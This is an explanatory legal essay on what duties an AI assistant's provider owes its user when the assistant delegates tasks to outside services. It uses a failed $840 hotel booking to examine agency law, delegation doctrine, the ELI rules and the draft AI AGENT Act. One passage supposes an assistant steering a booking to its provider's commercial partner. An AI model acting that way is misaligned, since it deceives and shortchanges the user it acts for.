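# Duties an AI assistant owes its user when delegating to outside services

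## How an assistant hands work to outside services

An AI assistant is software that acts for a user by planning steps and using tools. It rarely completes a practical task alone. To book a trip or pay a bill, it passes part of the work to an outside service, such as a website, a payment tool, another company, or another company's AI. The user often deals only with the assistant and may never learn which services took part. If one of them overcharges, leaks the user's data or keeps the money, someone has to decide what the assistant owed its user when it handed over the work.

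Private law has long had rules on when a human representative may pass work to a helper, how carefully they must choose and supervise the helper, what they must tell the client, and who pays when the helper fails. These rules need one adjustment for an AI assistant, because software is not a legal person and cannot itself owe a duty. "The assistant's duty" is therefore shorthand for a duty of the provider, the company that supplies or runs the assistant.

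AI assistants have only recently begun handing work to outside services. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), by the law professor Noam Kolt, opens with that release and asks, among other things, whether such a system may "delegate certain activities to other agents (whether human or AI)". By August 2026 Google had begun limited tests of hotel booking by assistant for US users, according to *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026).

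### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a three-night hotel stay for at most $900. The assistant can't access any hotel's reservation system, so it has to find a service that can.

One common way for an assistant to reach an outside service is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic launched it in November 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now manages it. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's overview, also published by Model Context Protocol, describes three parts. The host is the application that contains the language model, here the assistant. The client is a connector inside the host. The server is the outside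 service's end of the connection.

The exchange starts with discovery, in which the client asks each server for a list of its tools. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. A hotel service might list one tool that searches for rooms by city, date and price, and another that books the room. Whoever runs the service writes these descriptions, and the list can change from one day to the next.

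Next, the assistant's language model selects a tool based on the descriptions and the user's request. The choice therefore depends largely on how each service describes itself. The tools page from Model Context Protocol calls this design "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and use tools automatically, without the user naming one. The same page says developers must treat annotations, the optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it doesn't explain how to decide which servers to trust.

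The client then sends the call, which consists of the tool's name and the values for its inputs. At this point the user's information leaves the provider's control. For a search, the inputs might be the city, the dates and the maximum price. A booking also includes the guest's name, contact details and some means of payment.

An assistant might pass on a user's payment credentials by typing a stored card number into a form. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for purchases that software makes on someone's behalf, uses a more careful method. According to the protocol's *Core Concepts*, the business first states which payment methods it takes. The assistant then obtains a payment token, a stand-in for the card, from the user's digital wallet and passes it to the business, which charges it through its own payment processor. The token keeps the card number off the assistant's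 systems while still letting the business take the money.

Sometimes the service needs something more before it can finish, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can respond to a call by requesting it, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, said it wanted this feature so that its tools could confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it. A hotel service could confirm a price the same way.

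Finally, the service returns a result, such as a list of rooms, a confirmation number or an error, and the assistant acts on it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a sample error for a departure date in the past; the model can correct the date and try again. On a longer job, the server may return a label for an unfinished order, such as a shopping basket, and the model has to include that label in later calls. After the last call, the assistant usually tells the user that the task is done.

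That report is only as reliable as the result it is based on. A client can check a result against a schema, but this only checks its form, such as whether it contains a confirmation number where the schema expects one. A correctly formatted number passes even if no hotel is holding a room.

How much of this the user sees depends on the product. The tools page recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that some systems pause for approval before each action while others run whole sequences unsupervised. They call the difference a design choice. One user might approve the hotel, the price and the payment separately, while another sees nothing between making the request and being told that the room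 is booked.

An assistant can also delegate without a protocol. Operator used websites as a person would. An assistant of that kind follows the same steps as one using a protocol, but works through ordinary web pages and forms. It finds a booking site, reads the page, fills in the form and reads what the site displays next.

### What the protocols govern

Some outside services are themselves AI systems, and a second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets other systems send them work. Google launched A2A in April 2025. Its first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Each participating system publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another system reads the card and sends a task to the system it describes, without a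 person arranging the handover. Huawei already uses A2A on its phones, where the built-in assistant, Celia, can pass long-running tasks to AI systems inside individual apps.

The two standards differ in how much judgement they leave to the outside service. An MCP tool has a described input and a described output. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) says that under A2A the remote system "decides how to complete the work behind its endpoint". Its example is a restaurant whose ordering system asks a supplier's system for an ingredient. The supplier's system can quote a price, ask questions over several rounds and suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out. The restaurant's system follows the progress of the task but does not need to see how the supplier's system is doing it.

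An assistant booking a hotel with MCP tools might run a search, compare the rooms itself and then call the booking tool for the one it prefers. With A2A, it could send another system a single request to find and book three nights under $900, and let that system decide which hotels to consider and which other services to use. Much of the judgement that the user entrusted to the assistant then moves to a company the user did not pick.

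The boundary is not sharp in practice, since one company can use both standards. Booking.com, for example, announces its MCP server in an A2A card (Lane, 2026, *Booking.com Announces Its MCP Server In An A2A Card*). UCP can run over either standard. *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that UCP had a draft specification for hotel booking, which Google planned to adopt over the following months.

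None of these standards tells a service how to behave once the connection is up. Genasci Smith and colleagues make the point most directly: the industry built MCP and A2A to solve how systems connect, "not to govern what happens during those interactions". In their account the protocols set no framework for consent, place no limit on how much data a service may collect or what it may do with that data commercially, and create no obligation of loyalty to the user. (MCP leaves even authorisation optional.)

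The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview says that a host must obtain the user's explicit consent before exposing data to a server or invoking any tool. But MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves them to the people who build the applications, so an assistant that skipped the consent step could still connect.

Verified identity has a similar limit. Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires a platform to check that a service's published definitions come from the domain whose name they carry, but states that this proves who controls the name, not that the service is trustworthy. A dishonest booking company can legitimately own its domain. A team at Eon, a cloud data company, moved parts of its own assistant onto A2A and reported the results in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The team found that the protocol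 did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. They would still choose A2A. This is one company's experience with its internal systems, but these gaps would matter more between unrelated organizations.

Rules of conduct therefore have to come from somewhere else, and the oldest body of such rules is the law of agency.

### Principal, agent and the others

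Technology companies use "agent" for almost any AI system that acts with some independence, but the legal meaning is narrower. The *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of US common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One of them, the principal, agrees to have the other, the agent, act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to this. If a court treats the hotel request as agency at all, the user is the principal and the provider is the agent.

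An agent's relationship with the principal creates duties of loyalty, care and obedience. Loyalty means putting the principal's interests first within the task and taking no undisclosed gain from it. Care means acting with the competence and diligence of a reasonable person in that role. Obedience means following the principal's lawful instructions, such as a $900 ceiling. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany impose similar duties between the two parties through mandate, a contract by which one person agrees to act for another.

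When an agent brings in someone else, the newcomer may stand in one of several positions.

A sub-agent is a person whom the agent appoints to do work that the agent had undertaken to do for the principal. The American Law Institute adds that the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct, and that the sub-agent is also an agent of the principal. The sub-agent therefore owes duties to the user as well as to the company that appointed it. Because responsibility is part of the definition, whether the appointing agent is responsible for a given service's conduct depends largely on whether that service is a sub-agent.

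A substitute takes the agent's place, with the principal's permission, and deals with the principal directly. An assistant would be arranging a substitution if it passed the hotel request to a human travel agent who then took over and wrote to the user about rooms and prices. The first agent is usually responsible only for choosing the substitute sensibly and giving proper instructions.

A counterparty is on the other side of the bargain and does not act for the user. A hotel that sells the user a room, for example, must provide what the contract promises, and the law forbids it to defraud anyone. But it may charge the highest price the user will accept, which would be disloyal if an agent did it to a principal.

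Sometimes the outside service is only an instrument. One of the sample tools in the Model Context Protocol's documentation adds two numbers. If the assistant uses it to total three nightly rates, no outside party has taken on the user's task or exercised judgement about it. The provider is doing its own work with a calculator, so the natural questions are whether the calculator was fit for the job and whether the assistant used it properly.

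A call to the adding tool and a call to a booking tool have the same format but can carry different duties. The legal difference depends on what the service has agreed to do and for whom. A service that searches the market and books a room for the user looks like a sub-agent. The hotel itself is a counterparty, even if the assistant reaches it through an identical call.

Booking companies are hard to classify because "booking service" describes several different businesses. One may search on behalf of travellers, another may sell rooms on behalf of hotels, and a third may buy rooms in bulk and resell them in its own name, which makes it the traveller's counterparty. Some act for both travellers and hotels at once. The American Law Institute accepts that an agent may have more than one principal in the same transaction, but requires the agent to deal with each in good faith and to tell each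 that it also acts for the other.

The commerce protocols offer clues about whom an outside service works for. In the payment standard AP2, the user delegates to a shopping assistant, and AP2's *Core concepts* describes a counterpart, an interface or AI system that works for the merchant and may negotiate the contents of the purchase. An AI system that answers the assistant's questions about rooms may thus be working for the seller. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) uses a term from the payments industry, merchant of record, which its *Glossary* defines as the legal entity responsible for the sale. Hotels that take bookings through Google's version remain the merchant of record, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the hotel is clearly the seller in those bookings. But the term only identifies who made the sale, and a company between the assistant and the hotel could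 still have been acting for either of them.

### The booking that fails

The hotel request from the start of the process is the working example for every duty discussed below. The user asks for a three-night stay for at most $900. The assistant uses an outside booking service, which takes $840 and never books the room. The user then pays $1,150 for a late replacement.

The user expected to pay $840 for the stay but has paid $1,990, including $1,150 for the late replacement room. The $1,150 loss consists of the $840 that bought nothing and the extra $310 that the replacement cost compared with the room the user thought was booked.

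## Who owes the duties when the assistant is software

The user in the hotel example is $1,150 out of pocket. The first question is whether the provider owed the user a duty at all, which is less obvious in US law than it looks. The usual starting point is comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which rules out software as either a principal or an agent because only persons can fill those roles. Instead, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the person using it are the same as when any other tool breaks.

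The rule is also practical, because a duty is of little use unless someone can enforce it, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an AI system has no assets from which to pay a judgment. Scholars have long asked whether the law should make AI systems legal persons, as companies are; Kolt treats a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum as the seminal work. Personhood alone would do little for the hotel user, who could not collect $1,150 from an assistant with no money. The provider could also argue that the user should pursue the assistant instead. Legislators could require each assistant to carry insurance, but the provider would presumably have to buy it, so it would be simpler to put the duty on the provider.

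The instrument rule causes trouble once the assistant passes work on. If the assistant is the user's instrument, like a phone or a web browser, then in law the user chose the booking service, sent it the dates and paid it $840, even though the assistant picked the service and sent the payment. No agent delegated anything, so the rules on when an agent may delegate, how carefully it must choose and when it answers for a sub-agent do not apply. The user can still claim against the booking service. The user can also claim against the provider, roughly as a buyer can against the maker of a faulty tool, on the ground that the product did not do what the contract promised or perhaps that the company designed it carelessly.

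### Whose instrument?

Either the user or the provider could be "the person who uses" an assistant that runs on a company's servers, and part of the difficulty comes from assuming that it must be the user. The user types the request, but the provider operates the software, writes its standing instructions, decides which services it can reach and can change or stop it at any time. A human travel agency also books through software, and that software is the agency's instrument because the agency uses it to do work it agreed to do for the customer. Similarly, if a provider has agreed to arrange the user's booking, the assistant is the provider's instrument for keeping that promise. The provider can then be the user's agent without the software being treated as a person.

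The comment fits much better when a user downloads an open-source assistant, such as OpenClaw, and runs it at home, because its developers published a program without agreeing to book rooms for anyone.

Most commercial assistants fall between the travel agency and the downloaded program, so a court would have to look at what the company undertook to do. A company looks much like an agent if it advertises finished bookings, stores the user's card and picks the outside services, and like a supplier of tools if it sells a program that carries out the user's own step-by-step commands. The provider's terms of service may well call the product a tool and deny any agency, but under the Restatement, agency exists if its elements are present, whatever the parties call it.

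Consumer Reports, the US consumer organisation, describes a range of models for this relationship, from a fiduciary (someone the law requires to put another person's interests first) to a technology provider. In the hotel example, a fiduciary would have to justify sending $840 to that particular booking service. A technology provider would owe the user working software and honest advertising, and might meet both duties even if the user had to stay somewhere else.

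Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that the common law will treat providers as fiduciaries. They argue that agency requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, and that users do not control the companies that develop and deploy assistants. They accept that a company purporting to transact for a user plays a role analogous to an agent's, but they regard agency law only as a template for the duty and conclude that a legislature or regulator would have to impose it.

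Requiring direct control of each action is stricter than the Restatement's definition, which asks only that the agent act subject to the principal's control. Clients, for example, seldom supervise their lawyers step by step. A user can set a $900 ceiling, reject a hotel or tell the assistant to stop, and principals give their agents the same kinds of instruction.

A better argument for their conclusion is that the user directs one booking but has no say in how the provider ranks booking services or whether it accepts commission from them. The provider makes those choices for all its customers at once. A judge might regard control over the task as enough for agency, or might see a customer using the features of a product. Both readings are reasonable, and a user with $1,150 at stake can't know in advance which one a judge will adopt.

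### Borrowing from agency law

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt describes as the most comprehensive treatment of the subject, Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the bolder argument that the law could treat a program as a legal agent without first granting it full personhood. Roman law offers a grim precedent, since enslaved people could make contracts that bound their owners but had no legal standing of their own.

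This approach is attractive because it brings in the law of authority. If an assistant is only a tool, whatever it agrees to is the user's own act, subject to the law of mistake. If it is an agent, the user has to honour only deals within the authority the user gave it, or the authority the other side could reasonably believe it had. Say the assistant ignored the $900 ceiling and accepted a room at $1,400. Whether the hotel could hold the user to that price would depend on what the user had led the hotel to believe about the assistant's authority.

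But the assistant in the working example stayed under the limit. The user needs a party that is able to pay damages and that had a duty to take care in choosing and checking the booking service. Calling the program the user's agent does not identify such a party. Calling it the provider's agent might, but only if the provider already owed the user a duty, and the reason to think it did would again be that the provider undertook the work.

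Kolt uses agency law more modestly, to find problems. The article pairs the legal doctrine with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which covers the costs and trade-offs of relying on someone else to act for you. In one of its examples, a user tells an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open questions about delegation, which methods are acceptable, and how often the system should report back. Instructions to human agents have the same gaps, and the common law has developed principles for filling them.

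This analysis identifies the right weak points in the hotel booking. The user did not know which service the assistant had chosen, had not said whether the assistant could pay before the room was confirmed, and could not tell whether the provider earned a commission. Kolt is less hopeful about the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may not work well on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale no human representative could match. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

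Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that an assistant's disloyalty can be hard to prove in court. An assistant often has to infer what its user wants, and a plausible but mistaken inference can be hard to tell apart from favouritism. If an assistant books a hotel that belongs to its provider's commercial partner, it may have misjudged the user's taste, or the provider may have biased the choice.

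None of this makes anybody liable, and Kolt's framework does not depend on a court finding a legal agency relationship. A judge cannot order a provider to pay $1,150 just because its relationship with the user resembles a principal-agent problem. The judge needs a legal rule that imposes the duty on the company.

### A duty imposed by statute

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to enact that rule. Their proposal has a forerunner in the "information fiduciary", an idea from the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain. As Goodman recounts, they proposed that digital platforms should owe their customers obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. The newer proposal covers companies whose software acts for users, so a disloyal choice can directly cost them money.

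The duty would fall on both the developer that trained the underlying model and the deployer that offers the assistant to users. Each company would owe it only while an assistant under that company's control is acting on a user's behalf with delegated authority, and only within the scope of that delegation. This limit is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a US statute on workplace benefit plans, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A company could thus owe loyalty when its assistant books a trip but not when the company sells advertising elsewhere.

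This avoids both obstacles in the common law, because nobody has to treat software as a person or show that the user controlled the provider. However, the proposal might not cover an ordinary hotel booking at first, because Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors that regulators already supervise, such as healthcare and finance.

More importantly, they argue for a duty of loyalty, and the failed booking may not involve disloyalty. A provider that earned no commission and let its assistant choose a bad service may have been careless, but it did not put anyone's interests ahead of the user's. A statute meant to cover the working example would need a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty.

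### When several companies share control

Cheong and co-authors argue that no single party fits the role of agent, because control over an assistant is spread across the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that builds the product and the makers of the tools it calls. This contradicts the assumption made so far that the user deals with a single provider.

The hotel example illustrates the objection. One company trained a model that favours well-written tool descriptions. A second runs the model on its servers. A start-up wrote the assistant's instructions and put its name on the app, and a fourth company supplied the search tool that listed the bad booking service first. Each can plausibly blame the others for the choice.

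This correctly explains what caused the loss, but it is a weaker argument against agency, because the control in the Restatement's definition is the principal's control over the agent. An agent does not have to control all the equipment it works with. A law firm answers to its client for its work even though other companies wrote its document software and run its email. The start-up in the example made the offer that the user accepted, so it is the natural party to owe the duties, and it can pursue its own suppliers afterwards. Companies can arrange this by contract. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, already advises in-house lawyers to require that contracts with suppliers of AI agents address security, logging, incident notification and liability.

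The reply has a gap, because the start-up may have no money and may be unable to detect a preference trained into someone else's model. Giving the developer a duty as well, limited to what it controls, closes some of that gap, which is a good reason to prefer the two-company version in the Stanford proposal. The toolmaker's duties to the user, if any, depend on whom it agreed to act for.

Two sets of draft rules, one European and one American, show how legislators might deal with these problems.

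### The ELI Model Rules

The European Law Institute (ELI) is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics that drafts proposals for European legislators. In 2025 it published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts, which grew out of a longer project on algorithmic contracts. The institute wrote the rules as a template for legislation, and they are not legally binding.

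The rules cover consumers, not businesses that use assistants for their own purchasing. They treat the assistant as the consumer's tool, so a contract made through it with a business such as a hotel counts as the consumer's contract. The company that supplies the assistant owes the consumer duties of its own, and the rules treat the consumer's arrangement with that company separately from the purchase.

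The American comment calls the software an "instrument," which seems to leave the provider owing little. The ELI avoids this result: it also treats the software as a tool, but attaches duties to whoever supplies it.

The law professor Sophia Tang has criticised the rules for still resembling agency law. The criticism has some merit, because nobody needs a special rule to attribute the results of an ordinary tool, such as a drill, to the person using it. A rule that attributes a contract to a consumer who did not choose its terms, combined with duties on the company behind the software, achieves much of what agency law achieves with a human representative.

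Whether the software is called a "tool" or an "agent" may matter little to the user so long as a solvent company owes the right duties. The label matters more where the rules don't cover a situation. If they didn't cover the choice of an outside service, for example, a judge who starts by treating the software as a tool might find no duty, while one who starts by treating it as an agent could apply the general duties of care and loyalty.

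### The AI AGENT Act

The American proposal goes further towards treating assistants as representatives. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as Senate bill S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill is as much a competition measure as a consumer one. It would require large online platforms to let users appoint an outside assistant to act for them on the platform, on the same terms as the user. In Goodman's example, an Amazon customer could bring their own assistant. If the customer chose Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure Alexa served the customer's interests.

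In return for access, assistants would have to meet duties of conduct. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) summarizes the bill, describing a "duty of loyalty" and calling for assistants to behave "in a fiduciary-like manner". The June text, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), uses neither phrase and instead lists specific obligations. These include acting with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, so the draft covers carelessness as well as disloyalty.

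The bill as introduced appears to be close to that draft. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that it has 25 pages, as the draft did, and cites the same sections of the US Code. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill also matches the draft on platform access, registration, penalties and the main duties, but does not mention the draft's restriction on passing a user's authority to another company's system, the clause most relevant to delegation. The June draft is therefore good evidence of what S. 5051 contains, though the wording may differ.

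The draft Act covers a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorised to interact with the provider of a large online platform. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. If the hotel booking service is small and the user has not authorised the assistant to deal with any large platform, the Act would not apply. Oddly, if the user has also authorised the assistant to shop on a large marketplace, it qualifies as a custodial user agent. Its duties would then arguably cover the hotel booking too, because the draft words them in terms of the user's online interactions generally.

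How an assistant connects to a platform may also matter. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill contemplates a separate access route for assistants and does not address an assistant that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. OpenAI's Operator worked through a browser.

The draft places the duties on the provider, which it defines as any entity that "operates or offers" such an assistant. That wording can cover both the company that runs the product and the one that markets it, which answers much of the objection about shared control. A developer that only trains the model, or a toolmaker that only supplies a search function, would apparently fall outside the definition. People who run an assistant for themselves are included, so someone using OpenClaw at home would apparently have to register before connecting it to a platform's interface.

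The main duties fall on the custodial user agent, which is by definition software and so not a legal person. The provider must maintain "reasonable measures" to ensure that the software complies. A "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the provider's own for enforcement and removal from the register. The aim must be to bind providers as well, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads the duties as falling on agents "and, effectively, their providers".

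Under this scheme, if a single booking fails but the provider had reasonable measures in place and no pattern exists, it is unclear what violation anyone could charge the provider with. Yet a different clause would let the regulator remove a provider whose assistant has violated the duties, apparently even once. Placing each duty directly on the provider would resolve the doubt.

Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their assistants used the new platform interfaces. The FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then evaluate each registration within 180 days. The FTC would treat a violation of the Act like a violation of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. When setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation.

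The hotel user could file a complaint with the FTC. The draft gives that user no right to sue, although another bill in Warner's July package, on AI-generated sexual abuse material, expressly creates one for survivors. State law would remain in force except where it is inconsistent with the Act, so the user could bring any claim that state contract or agency law allows.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users cannot see most breaches and each one tends to do an individual little harm. That is a reason to rely on a public agency, but the agency has to be willing to act. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, and warns that the bill, especially its registration system, may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. Goodman also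 doubts that the technology is ready, since investigators do not yet have reliable records of why an AI system acted as it did.

The bill leaves the two hardest private-law questions unresolved. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill does not settle when an assistant can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an authenticated assistant acts without authority.

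S. 5051 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it, with Warner as the only listed sponsor. If both houses don't pass it before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it. Other proposals may compete for attention. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley used a hearing on 30 September to promote a planned bill making technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, a position at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Such a law would address attacks but not a hotel booking that quietly failed. Warner's earlier attempt to open up large platforms, the ACCESS Act of 2019, never became law.

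## Permission to pass the task on

An agent needs the principal's permission to pass work on. If a provider owes its user an agent's duties, it may therefore breach one of them by sending the booking to an outside service, even if nothing goes wrong with the room. The user in the hotel example gave a budget and a length of stay but never mentioned booking services, so the provider's permission would have to come from something other than the user's words.

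The traditional starting point is the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". It rests on the principal having chosen this particular agent. Someone who asks a dealer to sell a painting relies on that dealer's eye, contacts and honesty, and gets something different if the dealer passes the painting to a stranger. In *Catlin v Bell* (1815), a ship's captain with authority to sell some goods could not find a buyer, so he sent them on to someone else to sell. The court held that he had no implied authority to do so.

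This reasoning applies less well to a software company, because nobody picks an assistant for a particular employee's judgement and companies always work through staff and machines. But the user did choose one company's way of ranking hotels, its handling of personal data and its reputation. Those choices have little effect if the assistant sends the whole request to another company's AI system.

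### The exceptions

A principal can always consent expressly. Courts also infer permission from trade custom, from necessity, and from the mechanical nature of an act.

In nineteenth-century England, custom allowed a country solicitor to handle London business through a London solicitor, but not to hand over the whole job and make the London firm the client's solicitor. A custom is weak evidence of what users agreed to if most users have never heard of it. Providers could argue that assistants customarily use outside services, and the download figures for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would support them, but those figures measure what developers do. People presumably expect an assistant to visit hotel websites, but fewer would expect it to let another company's AI choose the hotel.

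Necessity is a narrow exception to the need for permission. In *Gwilliam v Twist* (1895), a policeman thought an omnibus driver too drunk to continue, so the driver and conductor let a bystander drive the vehicle home, and the bystander injured someone. The English Court of Appeal held that the owners were not liable, because nobody had shown that the men could not have contacted the owners first. An assistant can message its user in seconds, so it would rarely meet that test. It might if the last room in town was about to be booked while the user was unreachable on a flight.

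An agent may pass on mechanical acts because they leave the helper nothing to decide. In an 1868 case, four liquidators jointly winding up a company could authorise one of their number to accept a particular bill of exchange (a written order to pay). They could not give him a general power to accept bills, because he would then have been choosing which debts to take on for all of them. A tool that reserves a room the assistant has already picked is like the liquidator authorised to accept one bill, while a service asked to find something under $900 is like a liquidator with the general power.

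Payment is harder to classify. In *Dunlop v De Murrieta* (1886), the Court of Appeal held that a shipbroker with authority to collect payment for freight could not pass that authority on. Collecting a fixed sum takes no judgement, but the person owed the money has to trust whoever collects it. A user likewise has to trust a booking service that takes $840 to pass on to a hotel.

California Civil Code section 2349 limits the exceptions to four. Unless the principal has specially forbidden it, an agent may delegate purely mechanical acts, acts that the agent cannot perform but the sub-agent lawfully can, acts that local usage allows agents to delegate, and acts that the principal has specially authorised the agent to delegate. The second exception may not apply to the assistant in the example, which has no access to any hotel's reservation system, because the word "lawfully" suggests that the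 legislature was thinking of legal obstacles, such as a missing licence. Even if the exception also covers practical obstacles, it would allow the assistant to delegate making the reservation but not choosing the hotel, which the assistant could do itself.

*Liability and Delegation*, an Irish reference work from Legal Guide, describes a looser approach. A right to delegate is readily implied for routine acts that need no special skill or personal confidence and that someone else could do equally well. Much of the work of booking a hotel fits that description.

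### De Bussche v Alt

The leading English authority on implied permission is the Court of Appeal's 1878 decision in *De Bussche v Alt*. Edward de Bussche, a shipowner on the Isle of Wight, wanted to sell two steamers, the *Nymph* and the *Columbine*, in India, China or Japan. In the summer of 1868 he consigned them to Gilman and Co., merchants in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Yokohama, and set a minimum price of 90,000 dollars for each ship. His lenders, who had a mortgage on the ships, wrote to Gilman that they understood it had no office in Nagasaki but had no doubt it could "appoint some good agent to do the business", and they urged it to choose with great care.

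William John Alt, a partner in an English trading house with three branches in Japan, heard about the ships and offered to sell them there. Gilman authorised him to do so, and de Bussche then corresponded with Alt's manager in Nagasaki on that basis.

Alt told Gilman that cash buyers were hard to find and suggested that he might buy a ship himself and resell it on credit. On 24 February 1869, before he and Gilman had reached any definite arrangement, Alt signed an agreement to sell the *Columbine* to a Japanese prince for 160,000 dollars. The prince would pay 75,000 in cash and the rest in two instalments. He already owed Alt money, and a second agreement that day set new dates for paying those debts. Alt paid Gilman 90,000 dollars for the ship, and Gilman sent the money to de Bussche. De Bussche didn't learn until June 1869 that his selling agent had become the buyer, and in 1873 he sued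 Alt for the profit on the resale.

Alt had dealt mainly with Gilman, so the court had to decide whether Alt was also de Bussche's agent. Lord Justice Thesiger, giving the judgment, said the maxim prevents an agent from passing on, without authority, obligations the agent undertook to perform personally. Because agency depends on confidence in a particular person, a court should not ordinarily imply that authority. But it should do so where the parties intended it from the start, as shown by their conduct, the usage of the trade or the nature of the business, or where an unforeseen emergency makes a substitute necessary.

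Selling a ship at whatever port it reached was a business of that kind, because no merchant had an office in every port. The court also treated the letters as express authority to appoint a substitute and as approval of Alt. A direct contract therefore existed between de Bussche and Alt, and Alt had to hand over his profit. De Bussche's four-year delay in suing did not defeat his claim.

The provider in the hotel example can use only part of this reasoning. Its assistant couldn't reach a reservation system, much as Gilman couldn't sell a ship in Nagasaki, so the nature of the business implies permission to use some booking service. But de Bussche knew who Alt was and wrote to his firm, while the hotel user knew nothing about the service and hadn't approved it. That makes it harder to infer either permission to hand over the choice of hotel or a direct contract between the user and the service.

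### What the permission covers

A principal who lets an agent use a helper has not necessarily agreed to deal with that helper. In 1881, three years after *De Bussche*, the Court of Appeal held in *New Zealand and Australian Land Co v Watson* that the owner of some goods had no contract with the broker who sold them, even though the owner's agent had employed the broker with permission.

At the other extreme, a principal can agree that a newcomer will replace the agent altogether, as in the High Court of Australia's *S. A. Joseph and Rickard Ltd. v. Lindley and Others* (1905). A group of traders had agreed to sell imported maize jointly through a committee. Their rules first allowed the committee to delegate the financial work to a firm, but five days later they changed "may" to "shall". A general meeting then approved an agreement in which W. & A. McArthur Ltd took over the bookkeeping,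 the collection of payments and all the financial responsibilities under the rules. When one member sued the committee for about £637 in unpaid proceeds, the court held that the committee no longer owed it, because the members had accepted McArthur in its place. They had known the firm's name and voted on the terms. A user who taps "allow" when an assistant asks to use a booking service has agreed to much less than those members did.

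In the United States, section 3.15(2) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) allows an agent to appoint a sub-agent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. A provider could reasonably believe that someone who asks for a hotel room wants the assistant to use whatever ordinary booking channel works. That belief is harder to defend if the service is obscure, requires payment in advance or takes over the choice of hotel.

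Apparent authority depends on what the outside service reasonably believes, and that belief must come from the user's own words or conduct. If a user links an account to a booking service and later tells the assistant not to use it, the service may still reasonably treat the assistant's next request as authorised. The service's appointment would then be effective, but the assistant's provider would have disobeyed its principal, the user.

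Permission also affects whose agent the booking service is. Under *§ 2350* of the California Civil Code, if an agent employs a sub-agent without authority, the sub-agent is that agent's own agent and has no connection with the principal. Under *§ 2351*, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does. So if the booking service agreed to a cancellation fee with a hotel, the user might have to pay it only if the assistant had permission to bring the service in.

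### The civil codes

Under section 664 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a person who has accepted a mandate may not, in case of doubt, transfer its performance to a third party. This presumption does not apply to using a helper. An assistant has transferred the task if it sends the request to another company and takes no further part, but calling a booking tool while staying in charge of the task is closer to using a helper.

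Section 664 may not apply to an assistant that charges a fee, because a German mandate in the strict sense is unpaid. Section 675 extends most of the mandate rules to paid work of this kind, but not section 664. If the paid contract is for services, section 613 contains its own presumption that the provider must perform them personally.

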